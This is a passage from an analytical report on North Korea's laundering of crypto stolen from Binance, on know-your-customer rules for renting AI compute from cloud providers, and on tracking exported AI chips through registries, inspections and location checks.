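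If Binance had lost $6.4 billion entirely in ether and bitcoin, and services had frozen the same 16%, the thieves would have lost about $1 billion and kept $5.4 billion. That is still a larger share frozen than at Bybit, and the Arbitrum council's willingness to act probably explains some of the difference. Stablecoin issuers can freeze stolen stablecoins very effectively if they act within about an hour, but this does little for an exchange that holds mostly ether.

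This also makes the 44% of little use for predicting the next theft, because an exchange's mix of coins depends on what its customers want to withdraw.

### THORChain and Kruw refuse

The FBI addressed its alert to decentralised finance services and node operators as well as exchanges, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Node operators run the computers that a network depends on, and the FBI's request included those behind THORChain. Ari Redbord, head of policy at TRM Labs, called it "pretty extraordinary" for the FBI to point to a specific service, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a Reuters report from 27 November.

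Chainalysis and Elliptic estimated that more than $600 million of the stolen money had passed through THORChain by then, though Elliptic cautioned that the figure may count some funds more than once. At face value, that is about a sixth of the money that nobody had frozen.

THORChain describes itself as decentralised. It says on its website that it does not "censor" transactions or check customers' identities, and presents this as a matter of financial freedom. In a video on 26 November, Chad Barraford, one of its founders, said that 98% of trading on THORChain was for people's own "financial freedom and liberty", and that if it shut down, criminals would find somewhere else to exchange their coins.

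The 98% figure can't be right for the weeks after the theft unless THORChain was extremely busy. If $600 million was 2% of its trading, the total was $30 billion in four weeks, or more than $1 billion a day. Barraford may have been talking about a longer period, and most of THORChain's users may well be lawful. That would be a reason not to shut the service down, but the FBI had asked only for a block on particular addresses and the coins coming from them.

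Hackers can move to another service when one is shut down, but the replacement is rarely as good. After the authorities took down the mixer Sinbad, North Korea's hackers went back to Tornado Cash, which was under sanctions at the time. TRM Labs estimates that THORChain earned as much as $1 million in fees from the launderers' swaps, about 0.17% of the $600 million swapped, while the hurried stablecoin swap cost the thieves 12.3%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 0.17% leaves out any loss on price and the launderers could take their time. Still, few services can swap hundreds of millions of dollars from ether into bitcoin without identifying the customer. If THORChain had refused, the launderers would probably have paid more or waited longer. The thieves in the Munchables case gave up $62.5 million partly because every way to move the money out was slow.

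Much of the money next goes through a Coinjoin, which combines several people's bitcoin in one transaction. Participants usually need a coordinator, a server that gathers them and assembles the transaction without holding their coins. Reiner reports that one coordinator, run by someone known as Kruw for users of the Wasabi Wallet program, handled nearly all of the mixing.

Tom Robinson, a co-founder of Elliptic, said the operator "refuses to block funds such as these". Reuters could not reach Kruw to ask why. The refusal matters because a coordinator can't seize coins but does decide which ones to include.

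Estimates of the amount mixed this way differ, although they all come from Elliptic. Reiner gives 3,930 bitcoin, worth about $247 million, plus another 2,310 by 20 November, for a total of about $396 million. AsiaOne gives $342 million a week later. Much of this money went through THORChain first, so adding it to the $600 million would count much of it twice.

Unlike Binance, which admitted in 2023 to breaking its own rules, THORChain and Kruw don't claim to screen their customers, so prosecutors have no promise to enforce. Governments can threaten the people involved, as they did with the developers of Tornado Cash, but this takes years, while stolen bitcoin often reaches a Coinjoin within hours of leaving THORChain.

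### Launderers who carry the risk

After a swap and a Coinjoin, somebody still has to exchange the bitcoin for ordinary money. TraderTraitor mostly leaves this to Chinese-language laundering networks, which take a cut and bear the risk that the funds will be frozen. Michael Barnhart of DTEX told Greig that TraderTraitor hands over its funds faster than other North Korean groups.

These networks offer services that North Korean hackers can't easily provide for themselves. White names exchanges with little or no identity checking, "money mules" who can pass such checks and lend out their accounts, and private brokers who trade directly with customers. She also mentions Chinese-language platforms such as Huione and the criminal escrow service Tudou Danbao. Escrow services hold a payment until both sides have delivered, so criminals who don't know each other can still trade.

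Publicly identified deals account for little of the stolen money. DL News reports that a partner in Hong Kong helped convert more than $100 million linked to the Bybit theft, about 7% of the amount stolen, and that Russian brokers cashed out at least $60 million in stolen assets. Huione's payments arm allegedly helped launder $37.6 million from three earlier thefts. If VOA's editorial is right that North Korea converted all the Bybit money, people who have not been publicly named handled most of it.

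The loss from a freeze falls on whoever holds the coins at the time. The stablecoins that Tether and Circle froze had left Binance about an hour earlier, so the thieves almost certainly still held them, and North Korea bore the loss. If launderers have since bought the remaining coins for a lump sum, the launderers would bear the loss from a freeze now.

Launderers' losses from freezes would still reach North Korea eventually, through the price launderers pay for stolen coins. If, for illustration, a launderer expects to lose 5% of a batch to freezes and wants another 15% for costs and profit, it will offer about 80 cents for each dollar of stolen coins. If it comes to expect a loss of 15%, it will offer 70 cents, and North Korea will get $100 million less on a $1 billion batch. The effect is delayed, because it applies only to coins that the hackers haven't sold yet. It is also smaller if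 North Korea can make several launderers compete for the coins.

### How much is left for North Korea?

Elliptic's figures imply that $3.58 billion was not frozen. On 20 November, about $2.35 billion of this was still in wallets linked to the theft, according to Reiner, so roughly $1.2 billion had gone elsewhere in three weeks. On 17 November alone, the holders emptied five of the nine largest Ethereum addresses tied to the theft, which contained about 488,000 ether worth $860 million. The dollar values are approximate because ether and bitcoin prices change from week to week.

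Money that has left those wallets hasn't necessarily been cashed out. On 27 November AsiaOne said the launderers were getting closer to cashing out some of it, and Elliptic says that coins from a Coinjoin still have to go through another service, such as a private broker. Redbord thinks the laundering could take months or even years. But if Barnhart is right, North Korea may already have its money, because it can be paid long before the launderers finish. Nobody can tell from a public ledger whether it has been paid.

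The launderers' cut is unknown. The Bybit thieves had about $1.46 billion left after freezes. The Binance thieves have about $3.54 billion left after freezes and the $40 million loss on their swap. Even if Bybit's launderers had worked for free, the Binance launderers would have to keep 59% of the $3.54 billion before the Binance theft brought in less than the Bybit theft.

The sum stolen from Binance is about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual economic output, according to AsiaOne. The unfrozen part is a little under a tenth of that output. If North Korea received only 10% of the unfrozen coins' value, it would get about $358 million, more than the whole KelpDAO theft. Redbord thinks even a small share would make the theft worthwhile for North Korea.

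Stealing from an exchange also costs little compared with the sums stolen. A 44% freeze can ruin an ordinary business that had to buy its stock, but the hackers had no stock to buy, so the theft would cover its costs unless they lost almost all of the money.

### The totals keep rising

North Korea stole about $2.0 billion in 2025, a record at the time. DL News' *How North Korean hackers stole a record $2bn in crypto* (2025) reported that Elliptic's count had already passed that mark with three months of the year to go. TRM Labs counts $7.4 billion for 2026 up to 30 October. The amount the hackers kept after freezes also rose, from more than $1.9 billion of the 2025 money to about $4.5 billion of the 2026 money.

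These figures are hard to reconcile with officials' claims of success, but they are also a poor test of those claims, because a year's total depends mostly on whether one very large theft succeeded. A single theft makes up 86% of the 2026 total. TRM Labs attributes 100 thefts to North Korea since 2017, worth a total of $12.8 billion, and five of them account for $9.1 billion. The other 95 average about $39 million each.

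Even excluding the largest theft of each year, North Korea stole about twice as much in the first ten months of 2026 (about $1.0 billion) as in 2025 (about $0.5 billion). However, thefts from KelpDAO and Bitget, an exchange that lost about $388 million, make up about two-thirds of the 2026 figure.

Greig reports Chainalysis's finding that the average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. If Chainalysis's total for 2026 is close to TRM's, there were about 40 attacks that year, and the average without Binance would be about $26 million, lower than in 2021.

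The companies' long-run totals don't match either. TRM's figures imply $5.4 billion stolen by the end of 2025, while Chainalysis counts at least $6.75 billion, a quarter more. Most of the difference is probably because the companies attribute different thefts to North Korea. Estimates of North Korea's share of all crypto hacking losses in 2026 range from 76% to almost 90%.

### The people doing the counting

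Almost every number here comes from Chainalysis, Elliptic or TRM Labs, which sell tracing and screening tools. Chainalysis's customers include police forces, exchanges and stablecoin issuers. TRM Labs runs the Beacon Network for sharing alerts. These companies' products look more necessary when theft totals are large and more effective when funds are frozen quickly. Elliptic says that static lists won't catch the thieves, and it sells continuous screening, which is meant to solve that problem.

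The numbers may still be right. The amount stolen from Binance and the stablecoin freezes are both visible on public ledgers, where anyone can check them. The three companies agree on the amount stolen to within about 1%, and the FBI, which doesn't sell software, reached the same conclusion about who was responsible. Figures that depend on judgement or private data, such as the annual totals, are less reliable.

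Companies that buy the data can also use it selectively. ICIJ reported that Binance had published an analysis to show it had cleaned up. Chainalysis said it had not done the analysis, and that the data Binance used didn't appear to include every category of illicit activity Chainalysis tracks.

Government agencies have their own reasons to emphasise good news, and the Justice Department's "about half" is a claim about its own work. White, a critic of the crypto industry with no tracing product to sell, concludes that North Korea is "mostly winning this arms race" because most of the stolen money that isn't frozen just after an attack is never recovered.

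### What would count as evidence of success?

Controls on cashing out are meant to make stealing less profitable, and perhaps less common as a result, rather than to stop break-ins directly. Showing that they work would require an estimate of what North Korea would have stolen and kept without them.

The most useful comparison is between coins from the same theft that could and couldn't be frozen. The Binance case allows this comparison, which suggests that issuers deprived North Korea of something like $2 billion. This is strong evidence that freezing stablecoins takes money from the hackers, but it doesn't show that they will steal less next time.

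Effective controls may not reduce the amount North Korea's hackers steal. US officials said in 2023 that cybercrime paid for around half of the country's ballistic missile programme, and UN sanctions close off many other sources of income. A state that needs a certain sum might respond to freezes by stealing more, so the total stolen could rise whether or not the controls are working. To find out if they are, researchers would need to know how often the hackers try and fail, and whether exchanges' security has improved or worsened over the same period, but failed attempts often stay private.

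Some government action targets the theft itself. On 12 November the Justice Department also announced that it had seized cloud-based infrastructure behind a North Korean campaign called FaceStealer, which it describes as "Super Intelligence-Enabled". The hackers exploit people's trust in video calls and personal contacts, and have stolen more than $400 million in 18 months. If thefts of that kind now decline, the seizure may be the cause, and a study of freezes would have to account for that.

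The price that launderers pay for stolen coins would be a better measure of this cost than the amount stolen. If freezes are making the coins harder to sell, the price should drop, and it should drop further for coins that an issuer can block than for ether or bitcoin. Investigators could learn the price from seized messages or from launderers who cooperate after an arrest. Publishing even a rough price range for several years in a row would show more about what the controls cost North Korea than another total of frozen funds.

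## Can cloud providers know who rents AI compute?

Tether and Circle could freeze most of the stablecoins stolen from Binance because issuers keep some control over their tokens after selling them. A cloud provider keeps even more control over its chips, since customers buy only time on them and the provider can cut off access at any point. To use that power well, the provider has to know who the customer is and preferably what they are doing.

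In 2023, no US law required cloud providers to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Sanctions law barred them from serving listed people but didn't require them to ask who their customers were.

### What Egan and Heim proposed

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require KYC checks on only the largest customers. Their threshold is a total number of operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. They suggested starting at about the number used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached, and reviewing the threshold regularly.

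A company approaching the threshold would have to give its provider proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and board members. It would also have to give the names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and ID numbers of its key staff and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would check all this against government registers, ask what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer was subletting it to.

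The provider would then keep records of the customers it served and refused, and report those that fitted the government's "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include being on the sanctions list or the Entity List (foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US technology), strong ties to a country of concern, or unclear sources of funding. A request for far more compute than leading models typically need would also count. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to cut a customer off.

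Checks like these are more practical for large compute orders than for crypto accounts. These orders cost tens of millions of dollars, and customers usually negotiate them with a sales team because they need to reserve thousands of chips. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, with access ending at 100% if the checks are still incomplete. A provider could spend weeks on each customer, whereas the former OKX employee who spoke to ICIJ had a few minutes per alert.

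Banking history suggests that a legal duty alone wouldn't be enough to make cloud providers comply. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply.

### What a provider can see

A provider knows who signed the contract, who pays and which internet addresses the customer connects from. It also knows the type and number of chips, how they are networked and how long the customer uses them, because it bills for all of this. It usually can't see the customer's code, data or model, because privacy terms or the technology prevent it.

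A customer's hardware order gives some idea of what the compute is for. Chips training a large model have to exchange results constantly, so developers want thousands of them in one tightly connected cluster. Running a finished model for many users requires less communication between chips, because different chips can handle different requests. A provider therefore has reason to question a customer who claims to run a chatbot but orders a large training cluster. Egan and Heim thought that patterns in network traffic might also distinguish training from use, but left this for later research.

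None of this shows whether the work is harmful, because a cluster training a model to design medicines can look the same as one training a model to design poisons.

The customer named on the contract may also be a front company or a reseller. Beneficial-ownership checks are meant to identify who owns or controls the customer, but they depend on company registers, where fronts can file false information. A front renting thousands of chips would at least have to explain where tens of millions of dollars came from.

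### What the threshold catches

In a 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan supported the threshold of 10^26 operations that President Biden had adopted in an executive order that October. Providers bill in chip-hours (one chip for one hour), so a threshold in operations has to be converted to chip-hours.

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 35% of that in practice. It then does about 1.26 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations would take about 79 million chip-hours. A hundred of the same chips running for a week use 16,800 chip-hours, about 4,700 times fewer.

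| Operations | Chip-hours | Chips to finish in 90 days | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 79 million | 36,700 | 91 years |
| 10^25 | 7.9 million | 3,700 | 9 years |
| 10^24 | 790,000 | 370 | 47 weeks |
| 2 × 10^22 | 16,800 | 8 | 1 week |

The conversion from chip-hours to operations depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. A provider that assumed chips always ran at full speed would conclude that a customer had reached 10^26 operations after only 28 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim also note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because developers experiment first. A provider that counts every hour could therefore flag a customer whose final training run is well below the threshold, so the rule would have to specify how to count.

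These complications don't matter much for a company training one of the world's largest models, which any reasonable method of counting would catch. The threshold also can't stay fixed for long. If training compute doubles every 6 to 12 months, as Egan and Heim expected, it grows 8- to 64-fold in three years, and a threshold that once covered a handful of developers covers many more.

Small-scale misuse falls too far below 10^26 operations for better counting to catch it. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $159 million, while a week on a hundred chips costs about $34,000. Some models that need little compute already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons or help with targeted hacking, but Egan and Heim deliberately left them out of their proposal because monitoring everybody would produce too much information to be useful.

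Open-weight models widen the gap. Someone who downloads and adapts one benefits from all the compute its developer used, but the provider counts only the hours that person rents.

A threshold of 10^24 would still be 47 times too high to catch the hundred-chip job. A threshold of 2 × 10^22 would catch it, along with any university lab or start-up that spent $34,000 renting chips. The provider would learn these customers' names but not what they were doing. The names would have some value, since police often identify crypto thieves from exchange records long after the theft, and they would help providers refuse sanctioned customers. But a one-week job could easily finish before anyone read the report about it.

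### Splitting the work

Customers can also avoid a threshold by dividing the work. Egan and Heim compare this to "structuring" at banks, splitting cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. A 10^26 run divided equally among ten providers would put 10^25 at each, far below the 50% warning.

Splitting the training of one model across providers slows it down, because chips at different providers exchange data more slowly than chips in one cluster. Running a finished model is much easier to split because each request is separate, and so are small jobs that don't depend on each other. Splitting therefore works best for the uses that a high threshold already misses.

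Heim and Egan propose two remedies. Providers would share information about customers nearing the threshold through private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Providers would also report to the Commerce Department every six months how much compute they had sold to each region, so that a surge of smaller orders from China, for example, would be noticeable.

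The first remedy works only if a customer can be identified as the same customer everywhere, so it relies on accurate ownership information. Half-yearly regional totals could reveal a national effort to get around the rules, but not a single week's use of a hundred chips.

### A rule left unfinished

US efforts to identify cloud customers began as a response to hacking. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the order to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russia got into US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. Work on the rules stalled early in the Biden administration after the industry objected.

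Biden's October 2023 order revived the effort and added AI. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to report foreigners who used their services to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, which Heim and Egan supported.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to identify all foreign account holders and their beneficial owners, collecting names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and internet addresses. For large training runs, providers would also have had to report the expected compute, the start and end dates, and details of the model and the customer's cybersecurity. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to identify their customers too. The department could have made a provider close or refuse an account.

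The identity checks had no compute threshold, so they would have covered a foreigner renting a hundred chips for a week. They wouldn't have covered an American doing the same, or a foreigner using an American company to hide their identity.

The public comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Allison and Triolo expected final rules that year, but the department appears never to have issued them. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the AI reports. The identity checks, however, were based on an order Trump himself issued in 2021.

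A bill from June 2026 also suggests that the proposal is dormant. The Cloud Security Act would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to the Indian news agency IANS (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). There would be little need for this if providers already had to report such misuse.

### Chinese firms and chips in Southeast Asia

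US officials were meanwhile becoming more concerned about Chinese companies renting chips they weren't allowed to buy. Renting them was generally legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity over the cloud, and repeated this view in 2014.

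The most prominent case is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that has rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. US authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

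Moving the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal, but the department had long held that its rules didn't cover renting out the same chips from Malaysia. A perfect identity check would have shown Megaspeed who its tenants were, but it wouldn't have given the company a reason to refuse them.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

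Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre supplying "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns or controls their customers.

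An operator that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive needs a licence itself. Operators that already supply significant compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip that does 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold.

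This threshold is much stricter than 10^26 operations, which 750 chips would need about 12 years to perform at 35% efficiency. It is also easier to apply, because the operator only has to know how many chips its customers can use at once. But a hundred chips score 1.6 million, less than a seventh of the threshold, so the rule still doesn't cover a job that small.

The rule adds up chips across linked data centres, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer over several connected sites. It doesn't appear to add up what one customer rents from unconnected companies, so each operator might see an acceptable customer while nobody sees the total.

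The BIS exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users, is also hard to apply. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same national security threat. But the same chips can train other kinds of models, and an operator usually can't see what a customer is running on them. It would have to rely on the customer's description and whatever it could infer from the hardware.

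Liability requires "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. This standard is more lenient than the strict liability in sanctions law, but it discourages operators from avoiding obvious questions.

Nvidia has set its own limit, telling foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. This limit is crude because a provider that has 10,000 chips and charges everyone the same could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies without breaking it, which is more than six times the government's threshold. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reports that Nvidia has since warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

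### Pending bills and other countries

The November rule restricts remote access by controlling chip shipments. A chip that never leaves the United States isn't exported, so the rule doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company renting from a data centre in Virginia.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by extending export controls to remote access. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in 2025, and the House has passed it, but it was not law as of mid-November 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and co-sponsors the Cloud Security Act, welcomed the November rule as "an important step", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that support for tighter chip controls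 has also been growing among Republicans.

A January 2026 US rule in the Federal Register allows licensed sales of certain chips to China if the buyer, among other conditions, uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. US officials will have a hard time checking how well a Chinese data centre does this.

Rules elsewhere mostly put the duties on someone other than the cloud provider. Under the European Union's AI Act, crossing a threshold of 10^25 operations triggers obligations for the model's developer. Singapore may come closer to regulating the provider. *Singapore's AI Data Center Standard*, an opinion piece on the trade site Compute Forecast, presents the country's licensing of AI data centres as a template for permits on compute. Licensing a data centre isn't the same as checking its customers, though a government could make those checks a condition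 of the licence.

### What providers object to

Cost is the most obvious objection. Egan and Heim reply that their threshold would affect few customers and only large providers, which can afford the work. This is convincing at 10^26 operations, but it doesn't apply to the January 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign account. US financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022, which gives some idea of what broad checks can cost.

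Providers also doubt that they could verify customers' answers. Allison and Triolo point out that a cloud company can see heavy use of its chips but would have to take a customer's word about its safety testing and past security breaches. Supporters hope for technical methods that let customers prove what they trained without revealing the model. Egan and Heim described these methods as potential concepts in 2023, and until they work, a dishonest customer can lie about what it trained.

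Foreign governments worry about privacy and American power. Allison and Triolo cite French experts who warned President Macron that such reporting threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Heim and Egan reply that providers already collect usage data for billing, so limiting compute needn't reduce privacy any further. This is true of chip-hours, but the Commerce Department also proposed collecting details of customers' models and security practices, which providers don't need for billing.

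Competition law could also be an obstacle, because it is hard to detect customers who split their work across providers unless those rival providers share customer information. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what sharing is allowed, and note that it has already said companies can share information about cybersecurity threats.

The new rule has brought more specific complaints. Udinmwen reports that one foreign cloud provider said Nvidia's revenue limit would "definitely hurt business". Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment before the 19 January 2027 deadline on the threshold and on how the rule counts linked data centres together. The firm also thinks some of BIS's claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal can be contested.

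Of the objections, the crypto cases give the most support to the one that restrictions push customers elsewhere. After the authorities shut down the crypto exchange Garantex, its customers moved to Grinex. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that a blanket ban would push Chinese customers towards less regulated providers and encourage China to develop its own technology. They preferred to restrict particular companies and monitor the rest.

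The November rule makes this kind of move harder because it applies to the chips wherever they are. A customer who moves from an American provider to a Malaysian one needs the same licence if it uses the same chips. BIS has also added a licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. BIS has no such control over data centres that use Chinese-made chips, and an operator that smuggled in American chips is unlikely to apply for a licence.

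## Can AI chips be tracked after they are sold?

To catch an operator that smuggled in its chips, US officials first have to find the chips. No public ledger records where chips go, so someone can truck a server away from a site in Malaysia without creating a record that US officials can see.

A registry would help by listing every advanced chip by serial number, with its owner and location. Officials would also need to verify where a chip is after sale by timing a signal from it, inspecting the site or getting a declaration from the operator. Congress is close to requiring some form of location verification for exported AI chips.

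### How many chips have gone astray?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that smuggled chips provide up to 30% of China's capacity for running AI models and up to 40% of its capacity for training them, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true shares could be much lower. GeoComply has a reason to quote the highest figures because it sells location-checking technology. Any such estimate also requires guessing both the number of smuggled chips and China's total computing capacity.

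Prosecutions provide a lower bound for estimates of chip smuggling. In August 2025 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without licences. In November it unsealed an indictment of two Americans and two Chinese nationals. In March 2026 it brought charges over about $2.5 billion of servers, at least 25 times the value in the August case. That increase could reflect more smuggling, better policing or one very large scheme.

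If each chip costs $50,000 including its share of the server, the March case would involve 50,000 chips. The previous section's example needed only 36,700 to do 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a single scheme of this size could in principle supply a leading AI developer. However, the charges are allegations, and some of the servers may not have reached China.

Reuters reported in February 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls. The group also points to another way around the rules, citing an investigation into how chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC ended up inside an AI processor sold by Huawei. Tracking Nvidia's chips after sale would not address that case, because the problem was who ordered the chips from the factory.

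The best measure of what smuggling costs Chinese buyers would be the premium they pay over the price of the same chip in a market such as Singapore. This premium would be comparable to the 12% that the Binance thieves gave up to get out of stablecoins. If a chip sold for $30,000 in Singapore and $36,000 in Shenzhen, the controls would be adding 20% to the price, which a well-funded developer could easily pay. If it sold for $90,000 in Shenzhen, the developer could afford only a third as many chips as at the Singapore price.

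Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that vendors at a Shenzhen market openly sell Nvidia's H100, a controlled chip. Their sales show that smuggled chips are available but don't reveal the premium on them, since the risky part of the trade is over once the chips are in China. Being able to rent chips abroad probably also held the premium down. If the November 2026 rule on remote access works, smuggled chips should become more expensive.

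### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The largest open case concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) draws on New York Times reporting to describe how Megaspeed got its chips. In October 2023, the Commerce Department blocked sales of advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, a holding entity owned by a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, transferred the company to a new Singapore entity. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

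At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed up the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers did not need a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire thinks one of them may have been Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. US rules don't stop Chinese firms from buying AI chips inside the United States. Nvidia's list stopped direct sales but missed indirect ones, just as a search for exact matches among OFAC's crypto addresses misses indirect transfers.

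The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, reports that US officials suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, and that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang has acknowledged a relationship with her. China denies that she was involved in espionage. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation on 8 November. On 11 November, IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) noted that no finding had established that Jensen Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that anyone had compromised company secrets. He resigned in mid-November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after hearing from senior US officials.

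Jensen Huang changed his account of Megaspeed. In a statement to two House committees on 1 December, he wrote that Megaspeed hadn't diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". Two days later, he wrote to the Senate only that he "did not believe" it was doing so, which would remain true even if investigators proved diversion. He also left out his earlier assurance that Nvidia had complied with all export laws, though he told senators in person that it had (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

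Huang once told reporters in Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He later told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, and that he had probably become aware of the possibility around 2025. According to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), Nvidia's defence is that it didn't know. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials told the company.

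The committee's leaders were unconvinced before Huang answered any questions. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accuses him of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China. Megaspeed denies the allegations against it. The Commerce Department has since blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia, three of which have Megaspeed in their names, and the Justice Department's criminal investigation continues.

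McGuire thinks that the most important question for the hearings was how many chips went to China or to Chinese shell companies, and that Huang "could not, or would not" answer it. Nvidia may have been negligent, deceived or both. Regardless, officials would have less need to ask its chief executive if they had their own list of chips.

### What a list of chips would add

The simplest registry would start with the chip designer, which already knows who first bought each chip, and require every reseller to report the next buyer. If investigators later found a registered chip in the wrong data centre, they could use its serial number to find the last recorded buyer, which would then have to explain where the chip went.

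A chip registry is more like a cryptocurrency exchange's customer files than a blockchain, because a chip can move without an entry and a dishonest reseller can file a false one. Filing a false entry is still risky for the reseller, because the entry identifies the company that filed it.

The United States also needs a list because it allows some AI chips into China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. To tell whether an H200 found in Shanghai is contraband, an inspector needs to know which H200s had licences.

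### Inspections and declarations

Inspectors compare the list with the chips in the building, and they can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* listed chips chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 10% of the chips are missing, checking 29 gives a 95% chance of detecting it. If 1% are missing, inspectors need to check about 300 for the same chance, which is still manageable in a data centre with 10,000.

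The formula assumes that the operator can't prepare for the visit. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out that an operator with enough warning can move incriminating items off-site, and that nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason. An operator that knows the date could also borrow chips for the day, so inspectors need to read each chip's identity from the chip itself, not just count boxes.

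Declarations, in which the operator certifies that all its chips are present, are cheaper but weaker. They are reasonable evidence from a large US cloud company running its own data centre abroad, because it has a reputation and US assets to lose. A front company's declaration is worth little, as were the customer files Binance kept on the woman in the Chinese village.

### Timing a reply

The third check uses the speed of light. It needs a secret key stored inside the chip, where nobody can copy it, and a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known location.

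The landmark sends the chip a signed challenge containing a new random number. The signature lets the chip check that the challenge is genuine. The chip signs the number with its own key and sends back the result. The landmark checks the chip's signature against its registered identity and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

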